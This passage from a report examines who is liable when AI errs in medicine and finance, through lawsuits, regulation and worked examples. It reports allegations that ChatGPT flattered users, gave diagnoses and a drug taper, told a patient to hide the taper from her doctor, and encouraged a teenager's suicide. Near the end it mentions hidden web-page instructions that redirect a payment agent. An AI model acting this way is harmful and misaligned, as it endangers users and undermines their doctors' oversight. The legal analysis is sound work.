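In the cefepime case, the doctor departed from accepted practice by following the assistant. If the assistant had proposed the lower dose and the doctor had raised it, she would be at least as exposed to liability, because the log would be evidence that she had seen the correct dose and changed it.

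Medical boards can discipline a doctor even when nobody is hurt. Under 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for how she responds to its recommendations. If she follows one, she should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she doesn't follow it, she should record her reasons. This is sensible for a difficult diagnosis, but a doctor with 300 AI drafts to sign could not do it for each one, so she would be breaking the guidance on most days without anyone noticing.

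The General Medical Council likewise tells British doctors that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, is more willing to hold others liable. Under its policy, which doesn't bind courts, an organisation that forces doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should bear the liability. Developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses. The association has an obvious interest in this division, but it does place liability on whoever has control, much as Grote and colleagues recommended.

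Some states have written human review into law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. California requires clinics to label clinical messages to patients that are written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them first. A clinic can therefore omit the label by having a licensed professional review the messages, even if that person has little time to do it.

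The closest precedents involve older software. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgeon used a hospital's ordering software to request continuous oxygen monitoring after an operation. The software scheduled the monitoring for the next morning, and the patient suffered brain damage before then. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company in 2022, so a doctor placing an order does not automatically protect the company whose software mishandled it. The case is only partly comparable to the cefepime order, because Cerner's software followed fixed rules and was easier to examine in court than a language model.

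### Hospitals that record their patients

Many hospitals now use generative AI to listen to appointments and draft the notes. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, over its use of an AI note-taker made by Abridge. He alleges that the system recorded his appointment without his consent, in breach of California's privacy laws, and that his medical record contained a false statement that he had agreed.

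The suit is about privacy, so he does not have to show that a wrong note led to wrong treatment. Privacy claims are also easier to bring for a large group, because the same recording practice affected everybody, while a missed allergy affects one patient. If lawyers keep choosing privacy claims, hospitals may put more effort into consent forms than into checking the notes. A hospital could also have false evidence in its own favour, without anyone having lied, if the software automatically added the alleged sentence about consent to the record.

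In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarised patients' records for several Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate and could mislead hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, developers have no reason to invest in accuracy that buyers cannot observe. Enforcement against false accuracy claims addresses that problem directly, but it does not compensate harmed patients.

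Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle US criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid manufacturer and designed alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The alerts did not use generative AI, but a company could bias an AI drafting assistant's suggestions in the same way, and a busy doctor would find the bias harder to notice.

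### Insurers that refuse care

The largest group of lawsuits over AI and medical treatment concerns software that no doctor chose. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) reviewed 31 American cases, including both lawsuits and reported harms, in which AI affected a task that doctors normally do. They took 12 cases from two databases of health and AI litigation and 19 from a public database of AI incidents, and sorted them by medical task.

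Clinical decision-making, which includes deciding what treatment a patient needs, came up in 11 of the 12 lawsuit entries and 12 of the 19 reported harms. In 20 of those 23 entries, the tool's user was not a physician. Most of these users were health insurers refusing to pay for care or state governments cutting disabled people's benefits. They often refused care that the patient's own doctor had prescribed. No entry involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI.

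Requiring a doctor to approve every AI recommendation would have done little to help these patients, because their doctors had already decided in their favour. Mansi and Riedl also found that, after complaints, developers withdrew most of the poorly performing tools built for physicians. Doctors can complain to their hospital about a tool or stop using it, but patients whose insurer uses one usually have to appeal or sue.

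The 12 entries cover only ten lawsuits, because two appear in both litigation databases, and one of the ten is Humana's suit against the government. The databases collect disputes already known to involve AI, so they would miss an ordinary malpractice claim in which the AI never came up. The review is good evidence that insurers and state agencies cause harm through software, but it doesn't reliably show how often physicians do.

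The best-known of these cases is against UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer. The families of patients who had died sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. It is not generative AI. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, and that patients who appealed won over 90% of the time. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases, so that figure is not the program's error rate. UnitedHealth says the program guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

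In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court did not need to review the medical decisions to examine whether the company had kept that promise. An insurer could avoid such a claim by leaving that promise out of its documents.

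Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. Cigna's critics object to a simpler system, which compares the codes for a test with the codes for a diagnosis and groups the mismatches for doctors to reject in bulk. Doctors signed those refusals, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to reporting that the plaintiffs rely on.

Claims against state governments have gone better for patients. Mansi and Riedl report that judges often stopped the states' systems fairly quickly, because using them to cut vulnerable people's benefits violated those people's rights. In Arkansas and Idaho, disabled people challenged formulas that had reduced their home care or care budgets. These systems were not generative either. Private insurers' software stayed in use longer, since the same constitutional rights do not bind private companies.

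California has since banned insurers from using AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed professional to make that decision. Mansi and Riedl would go further by sharing liability among everyone whose tools affect a patient's care and by building software to help patients' lawyers contest decisions. They also raise the possibility of banning AI from coverage decisions that affect treatment. That ban seems too broad if it would stop insurers from using AI to approve care faster.

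### The pastor's suit over health advice

When a patient consults a chatbot at home, no clinician checks the answer, and there is usually no hospital or insurer to sue. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed with other lawyers on his behalf, gives his account of events.

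Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024 for everyday questions, and at first it advised him to see a professional when he asked about his health. The complaint alleges that it did this less often as the conversations grew longer. After he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. It encouraged him to rest in a recliner and suggested that his dizzy spells would not count as serious until he had eight to ten more.

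In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly answered, in language that drew on his religious faith, that the tenderness was very likely minor. Soon afterwards he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots. He says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

Four of his eight claims allege, under both strict liability and negligence, that the product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. They depend partly on whether a court treats a chatbot as a product. Another claim, closer to malpractice, relies on California's ban on practising medicine without a licence. A defendant who breaks a safety law can be presumed negligent if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. If that presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it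 took due care. But no court seems to have settled whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a user's question. Nippon Life faces much the same problem over legal advice.

The complaint also relies on a newer California law against AI systems that imply they are licensed health professionals. This part looks weak because, according to the complaint, the law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after Winters fell ill. The law also targets language suggesting that a licensed person is giving the advice, so it may not cover confident statements about symptoms.

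The remaining claims allege unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, and negligence by Altman personally. Winters, who used GPT-4o, alleges that Altman took over the safety work before the model's release and cut it from months to days. The negligence claim would hold liable someone who had control over the whole system, unlike most of the people Elish described as absorbing blame.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that treating chatbots as the whole explanation for people's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and had retired the model in February 2026.

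Pusateri's point about other causes is serious. According to Winters's own complaint, his family urged him to get medical help, and his earlier doctors may have made it harder for him to trust the next one. In California, though, a victim's own carelessness normally reduces damages without ending the claim. Pusateri's defence of the product is less convincing, because telling people that ChatGPT is not a doctor does not explain why it would offer a diagnosis and a treatment plan, if it did.

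Winters wants damages and court orders that would make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs urgent care and refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also wants OpenAI to pause its health products until outsiders have audited them. Ending a conversation might be dangerous unless the user first saw clear instructions to call for help. A total refusal would also hurt some users. OpenAI reported that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and some of them, like Winters, have already been to doctors who did not help. A court that found the product defective could award damages without writing rules for every medical question.

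### A drug taper and an overdose

Bowen Wan, a woman in Seattle with epilepsy, took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. She worried that problems with her memory and speech would make it hard to find a new job. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports her family's allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug in about 25 days, and later sped it up. The family also alleges that ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery when she had seizures, and that at one point it advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. She died in February 2026.

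Her parents sued in California in October, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they too accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can happen even to people who take their medicine, so the family cannot prove causation from that finding alone. But the link between the advice and the harm seems easier to argue than in Winters's case, because a dated schedule for stopping the drug is far more specific than general reassurance, and uncontrolled seizures are a known risk factor for such deaths.

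These plaintiffs also have better records than the cefepime patient would. WPXI reports that The New York Times found from the logs that Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. Because the whole conversation was preserved, nobody has to re-run the model to find out what it produced, and the parties can argue about whether the answers were reasonable and whether they caused the harm.

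The third suit concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He had also drunk alcohol. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, alleges that such personal advice broke OpenAI's own safety standards. If so, the parents could use those standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it keeps working to improve ChatGPT's safety.

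### Suits over suicide and delusions

Most lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of injuring someone concern mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

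OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI's terms of use required parental consent for teenagers and prohibited using the product for self-harm. The company also invoked Section 230, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. That defence has the same weakness here as it would against the cefepime patient, because the model composed the answers.

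The argument about causation is the strongest of these, because suicide usually has several causes and a long history of risk makes it harder to isolate one. The number of referrals is less helpful than it seems, because a jury would also want to know what ChatGPT wrote between them. The misuse argument is weaker because a company that offers a free chatbot to the public can foresee that some teenagers will ignore the terms and some people in despair will confide in it.

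In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions but does not decide who is right. Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three more suits to join in October. One concerns a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, who died by suicide and whose family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness. If they can prove that, OpenAI could not use the argument about earlier risk factors that it made against the Raines. The other two plaintiffs survived what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis.

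In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal lawsuit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) explains that the dispute was about overlap with cases in state courts, so the ruling barely addresses OpenAI's liability. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Any penalties the states win would not necessarily go to the families.

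### Which tools device regulators review

None of the chatbot suits involves a product that a medical regulator had approved for giving such advice. Regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK all start with the manufacturer's intended use for a product, which they judge largely by how the manufacturer describes and markets it. All three treat software sold to find tumours on scans as a medical device, but they usually don't treat a chatbot sold as a general assistant as one, even if millions of people ask it medical questions.

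In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises professionals. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it makes recommendations to a health professional
- it lets her review the basis for them independently, so that she does not mainly rely on the software

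The cefepime assistant might qualify if it showed the kidney results and the dosing guideline beside the draft. The FDA used to treat software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, but in January 2026 it relaxed this for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The last condition concerns whether the software makes it possible for a doctor to check each draft, so an assistant could avoid FDA review even in a hospital where a doctor has only 24 seconds for each check.

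That exemption does not cover advice to patients. A company that marketed a chatbot for diagnosing patients would normally need the FDA's permission. When the agency's advisers discussed mental-health chatbots in November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any built on generative AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care", a phrase quoted in the Winters complaint. Such wording helps keep a product outside device law, but it also gives plaintiffs an argument, because OpenAI was also inviting people to upload their records.

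European law covers more medical software. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses or dangerous drug combinations is a medical device. Current EU rules require an independent body to assess most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The UK still uses older rules, under which manufacturers can certify much of this software themselves and register it with the national regulator, the MHRA.

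| Tool | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that finds tumours on scans | FDA review | Independent assessment | Device; the level of checking depends on its function |
| Assistant that proposes doses to a doctor | May be exempt if she can review the basis | Device, normally with independent assessment | Probably a device, often self-certified |
| Note-taker that only transcribes | Normally outside | Normally outside | Normally outside |
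| Note-taker that writes clinical summaries | Usually outside | Depends on its stated purpose | Probably a device, according to NHS England |
| General-purpose chatbot | Outside unless marketed for diagnosis or treatment | The same | The same |

Regulatory review affects liability as well as safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients mostly cannot use state law to sue over the design of a device that passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices take a shorter route based on their similarity to an existing product, which gives the manufacturer much less protection. In the EU, courts can presume that a product is defective if it broke mandatory safety rules, but a patient harmed by a tool outside device law has fewer such rules to cite. A company therefore has a reason to make modest claims about its product in Europe, while a thorough FDA review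 could help it defend against lawsuits in the US.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that lets an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the pilot under an agreement with the state's AI office, which can suspend some state rules while a company tests a product. The system covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

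The patient answers questions about her health, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. Their review would catch a common fault, but probably not one that affects one patient in a thousand. Rare faults matter because renewing a familiar drug becomes risky in rare combinations of drug and condition. Metformin, for instance, is a routine diabetes drug that can become dangerous if the patient's kidneys have failed since her last prescription.

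Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions at the standard expected of a doctor. An injured patient would then have a company to sue and an insurer that might pay. She could argue that a competent doctor would not have renewed the drug, or that the software was defective, but no court seems to have decided which she would have to prove when a system prescribes by itself. The state's relief applies to its own licensing rules and is not immunity from a patient's claim.

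On De Chiara and colleagues' reasoning, there is a good case for making the developer pay when these renewals cause harm. Nobody checks individual renewals once the trial period for a drug class has passed, so holding a professional liable could not lead to more careful checks. The doctor who wrote the original prescription may not know about the renewal. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe more widely if a state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system, but it does not specify who would compensate a patient for a bad prescription.

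## Regulators' decisions and disputes over AI in finance

When a customer of a bank or investment firm loses money because generative AI misled them, the firm is normally the first to answer for it, whoever built the model. This is because the firm needs a licence for much of its business and usually has a contract with the customer. Regulators in the United States, the UK, the EU and Singapore all take roughly this position. They mostly apply rules that predate generative AI, and none appears to have published a penalty against a firm for something generative AI told a customer.

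### Duties that come with the licence

Financial firms owe duties to their customers whether those customers deal with a person or a program. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to ordinary customers and to give them the information they need. In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest, and an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty.

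FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to make sure the firm follows the rules. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded brokers that this requirement applies to generative AI, including tools they buy from others. A broker whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails to clients must be able to show how it checks those emails.

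Record-keeping rules make some errors easier to trace in finance than in a hospital. American brokers must keep business communications with customers for at least three years, so a customer has a good chance of finding the chatbot's exact words in the firm's archive, though perhaps not the model version or the documents the model drew on.

A firm cannot easily pass the blame to its supplier. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), Britain's financial conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), holds firms accountable even for complex third-party models and does not accept a lack of explainability as an excuse. This suits a large bank better than a lone financial adviser, who, like a solo doctor, has little power to test the software.

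### A wrong answer about a mortgage

Suppose a woman in England owes £200,000 on a mortgage whose fixed rate ends in six months. Under her contract, she can repay 10% of the balance early for free but must pay a 3% charge on anything above that. She inherits £50,000 and asks the bank's chatbot whether she can put it all towards the mortgage now. The chatbot says there is no charge. She pays, and the bank charges her £900, 3% of the £30,000 above her free allowance.

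The bank could point out that the contract she signed states the charge correctly, but FCA rules require a lender's communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, and she had asked the bank a direct question. She would complain to the bank first and, if it refused to pay, could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and decides what is fair and reasonable. Its decision binds the bank if she accepts it. She would need the chat transcript but would not have to explain how the model works or which company caused the error.

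Compensation normally puts a customer where she would have been with correct information, which may not be the same as honouring the false answer. If she had known about the charge, she might have paid in £20,000 and kept the other £30,000 in savings for six months. She would have earned £600 on the savings at 4% interest, but paid £675 more in mortgage interest at 4.5%. Her loss is therefore the £900 charge plus £600 minus £675, or £825. If she would have repaid everything anyway, the false answer cost her nothing, although the ombudsman might award a small sum for the upset.

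She could also sue for negligent misstatement or for breach of the FCA's mortgage rules. The Consumer Duty gives her no right to sue, so only the FCA can enforce it in full. Few people would go to court over £825. The FCA's powers matter more if the chatbot misled thousands of customers, because the FCA can require a firm to find and compensate them. Unlike a misprinted leaflet, which has the same mistake in every copy, a language model may have answered some customers correctly and others wrongly, so somebody would have to search the transcripts.

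### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's liability for its chatbot concerns an airline, Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

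Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In his 2024 decision, tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

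The reasoning would help the mortgage customer because it deals with a company that gave a wrong answer in one place and the right one in another. English courts apply similar principles to negligent misstatement, and the UK taskforce's lawyers take much the same view of company chatbots.

The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt* does not bind other courts, though, even in British Columbia, and the tribunal usually hears claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada also gave it no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had little reason to think that the airline had been careful. A bank that could show months of testing and a very low error rate would have a better argument that it took reasonable care. The conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not a large language model. The tribunal did not consider answers that vary from one customer to the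 next.

A bank might try to avoid liability by warning that its chatbot can make mistakes. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case on careless statements, a bank escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had disclaimed responsibility. But both parties were businesses. Consumer law now limits unfair disclaimers, and a bank that invites customers to ask a chatbot about their mortgages would struggle to argue that they should not rely on the answers.

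### Named senior managers in the UK

British regulators can also hold individual executives accountable. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, and it has applied to banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her if it proves that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. A fine doesn't compensate the customer, but it gives an executive with power over the budget a personal reason to prevent the error.

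Requiring a firm to identify a responsible person in advance comes close to the tracing condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. A bank manager who set an impossible schedule like the doctor's would often work for someone the regulator already knew by name.

It can be unclear which senior manager is responsible for an AI system. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects the focus in many firms to be on the chief operations function, because its holder normally oversees technology. But if the head of mortgages had insisted on launching a chatbot before anyone tested it on early repayment charges, she would be a better candidate to hold responsible.

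FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* notes that no enforcement case has yet set a precedent on what a senior manager must do about AI. A 2023 case does set a precedent on suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 after finding that he had relied on a supplier's assurances without doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. He had been chief information officer at TSB when the bank's move to a new computer system went badly wrong in 2018. A manager who accepted a chatbot supplier's stated error rate without testing it could be criticised on the same grounds.

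The FCA has examined whether the regime will still work as AI becomes more autonomous. Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, led the study, which the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) summarises. He and his team published it on 6 July. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, set out its five levels of autonomy:

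- *operator*: the AI assists when a person asks
- *collaborator*: the person and the AI plan and act together
- *consultant*: the AI leads and the person guides it
- *approver*: the AI prepares the work and the person signs off key steps
- *observer*: the AI acts within agreed limits and the person monitors it

The Mills Review concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels but becomes harder to apply at the last two. If an AI model's behaviour drifts and nobody can see why it reached a decision, the regulator may struggle to identify the responsible manager, and she may struggle to show that she took reasonable steps. No respondent to the consultation wanted to change the regime's basic model. Mills suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing, but did not recommend a new senior role for AI.

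A loan officer who signs 300 AI-prepared decisions a day is an approver, much like the doctor who approves her notes. Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that merely asserting that a person is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime. They advise firms to document what that person is supposed to do and when she can intervene. Such a document would make it easier for a regulator to spot an unmanageable workload, though it would not give the loan officer more time.

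The Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA's board and is not binding. Members of Parliament wanted something more practical, and in January the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as help with applying existing rules, which firms had struggled to do in untested situations.

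BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. Senior managers have good reason to want more clarity, since they could lose their careers over a standard that nobody has defined. But firms could complete a detailed checklist without making any customer safer, and it would soon be out of date.

### Binding rules and guidance

Most of the documents that regulators have published about generative AI are not binding. The older rules behind them usually are.

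| Regulator | Main documents | Position on generative AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Supervision rules; 2024 notice | Existing rules apply to it | The rules bind brokers; the notice adds none |
| SEC, the US securities regulator | Duties of brokers and advisers; record-keeping rules | The duties apply whatever the technology | Yes |
| US federal banking agencies | Model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Left out | No |
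| OCC, which supervises national banks | Framework for examiners, 2026 | Covered | No |
| FCA | Consumer Duty; Senior Managers Regime | Firms and managers stay responsible | Yes |
| FCA | Mills Review; examples of practice | How existing rules might apply | No |
| ESMA, the EU's securities regulator | 2024 statement on AI in retail investment | Existing investment law applies | The law is; the statement is not |
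| MAS, Singapore's central bank and regulator | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Covered, along with AI agents | MAS guidelines are not law, but it considers compliance when it assesses a firm |

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive technology. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so American brokers and advisers must work out for themselves how their general duties apply to such technology.

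Under ESMA's statement, a firm's management is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers staff who use a public chatbot without their managers' approval. A firm is in a similar position to the hospital whose doctors open such tools in a browser, except that ESMA has warned the firm in advance.

Since 2011, US banking supervisors had expected banks to test and monitor the models they used, for example to score borrowers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced replacement guidance in April, which supervisors expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. KPMG (2026) explains that they can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices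 or breaks the law, so a bank could still face action over a misleading chatbot despite the exclusion.

State officials have been less patient. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI.

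Later in the year, after an October executive order, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to rank risks, and it would place the mortgage chatbot between the two. But the controls are only illustrative, so the framework is a source of good questions for examiners but doesn't specify what would be enough for a bank.

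### Enforcement cases

Several penalties look like precedents for generative AI but concern something else. They fall into separate groups.

| Case | What the regulator objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Output or supervision of automated systems** | | |
| Hello Digit, US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2022 | A savings app's algorithm moved customers' money and caused overdrafts | $2.7 million penalty, plus redress |
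| Two Sigma, SEC, 2025 | The firm knew of weaknesses in its investment models and took years to fix them | $90 million in penalties |
| **False claims to use AI** | | |
| Delphia and Global Predictions, SEC, 2024 | Two advisers exaggerated their use of AI | $400,000 in penalties between them |
| **Credit scoring** | | |
| Earnest, Massachusetts attorney general, 2025 | A student lender allegedly failed to test its underwriting models for unfair effects | $2.5 million settlement |

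None of these cases was about generative AI. Delphia and Global Predictions paid penalties for misleading investors about their technology, so their cases don't show who is accountable when a real AI system makes a mistake. The Earnest case is relevant when a model unfairly denies someone a loan, but it involved a scoring model, which gives the same result for the same inputs and is easier to test than a chatbot.

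In both the Hello Digit and Two Sigma cases, the company had known about the problem, and the regulator did not need to find a flaw in the mathematics. Hello Digit had promised customers that it would not overdraw their accounts and would repay them if it did, but it often refused to repay them. At Two Sigma, an employee used weaknesses the firm knew about to change models without permission. Some of the firm's funds lost money, and it repaid $165 million to affected funds. A bank that saw complaints about its mortgage chatbot and left it running would be exposed to regulatory action in the same way.

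In 2024 two British regulators also fined Citigroup's trading business £61.6 million for weak controls. In May 2022 a trader at the bank had made an input error and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The bank's software had shown him a pop-up alert, but he could dismiss it without reading all the warnings. The case involved no AI, but regulators are unlikely to be lenient with a bank that lets staff approve AI-drafted trades by clicking through warnings.

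### When an AI agent makes an unwanted payment

Suppose the mortgage customer now lets an AI agent spend up to £400 from her bank account on a washing machine. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, who bears the loss first if something goes wrong depends largely on whether she authorised the payment. A payment counts as authorised only if she consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way she had agreed with her bank.

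If a customer's AI agent pays £380 for a bad machine, her bank owes her nothing because she authorised the payment. Her best remedy is the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. That right does not cover hotel rooms or flights for particular dates, so an agent that booked the wrong weekend could leave her with the whole loss. She might then claim that the agent's provider had not used reasonable care.

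If a customer sets her AI agent a £400 limit and it pays £700, she can argue that she consented only to £400. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record showing that it passed security checks is not necessarily enough. The bank would reply that she gave the agent the means to pay and that the bank never saw the limit. Her case is strong if she set the limit with the bank and the bank ignored it, but much weaker if she only typed it into a chat with the AI company. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. Such limits would protect her better if banks could see and enforce them.

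A criminal might hide instructions on a web page that cause a customer's AI agent to send him money. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day after it learns of the problem. She has to report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months. She may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent with her security details. Courts have not settled whether giving a password to an AI agent is gross negligence, but a bank that knowingly accepts payments from agents would find it hard to argue that it is.

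Separate rules, in force since October 2024, require banks to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers who are tricked into transferring money to a fraudster. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The regulator wrote the rules with the deception of people in mind, and it is unclear whether a customer qualifies if the fraudster manipulated only the software that made the payment for her, without her involvement.

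Responsibility for plain errors is easier to assign. If the bank sends a payment twice, it must correct the mistake. If an AI agent enters the wrong account number, the bank has followed its instructions and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

These rules protect customers fairly well against criminals and careless banks, but poorly against an AI agent that misunderstands the customer. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider changing payments regulation for AI agents. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). For now, the regulator asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments from agents at all and what liabilities they would take on, according to Albu's *FCA sets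 out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Freshfields says that firms will probably ask a person to confirm every step if they cannot tell who would bear a loss. That would prevent many unwanted payments but remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

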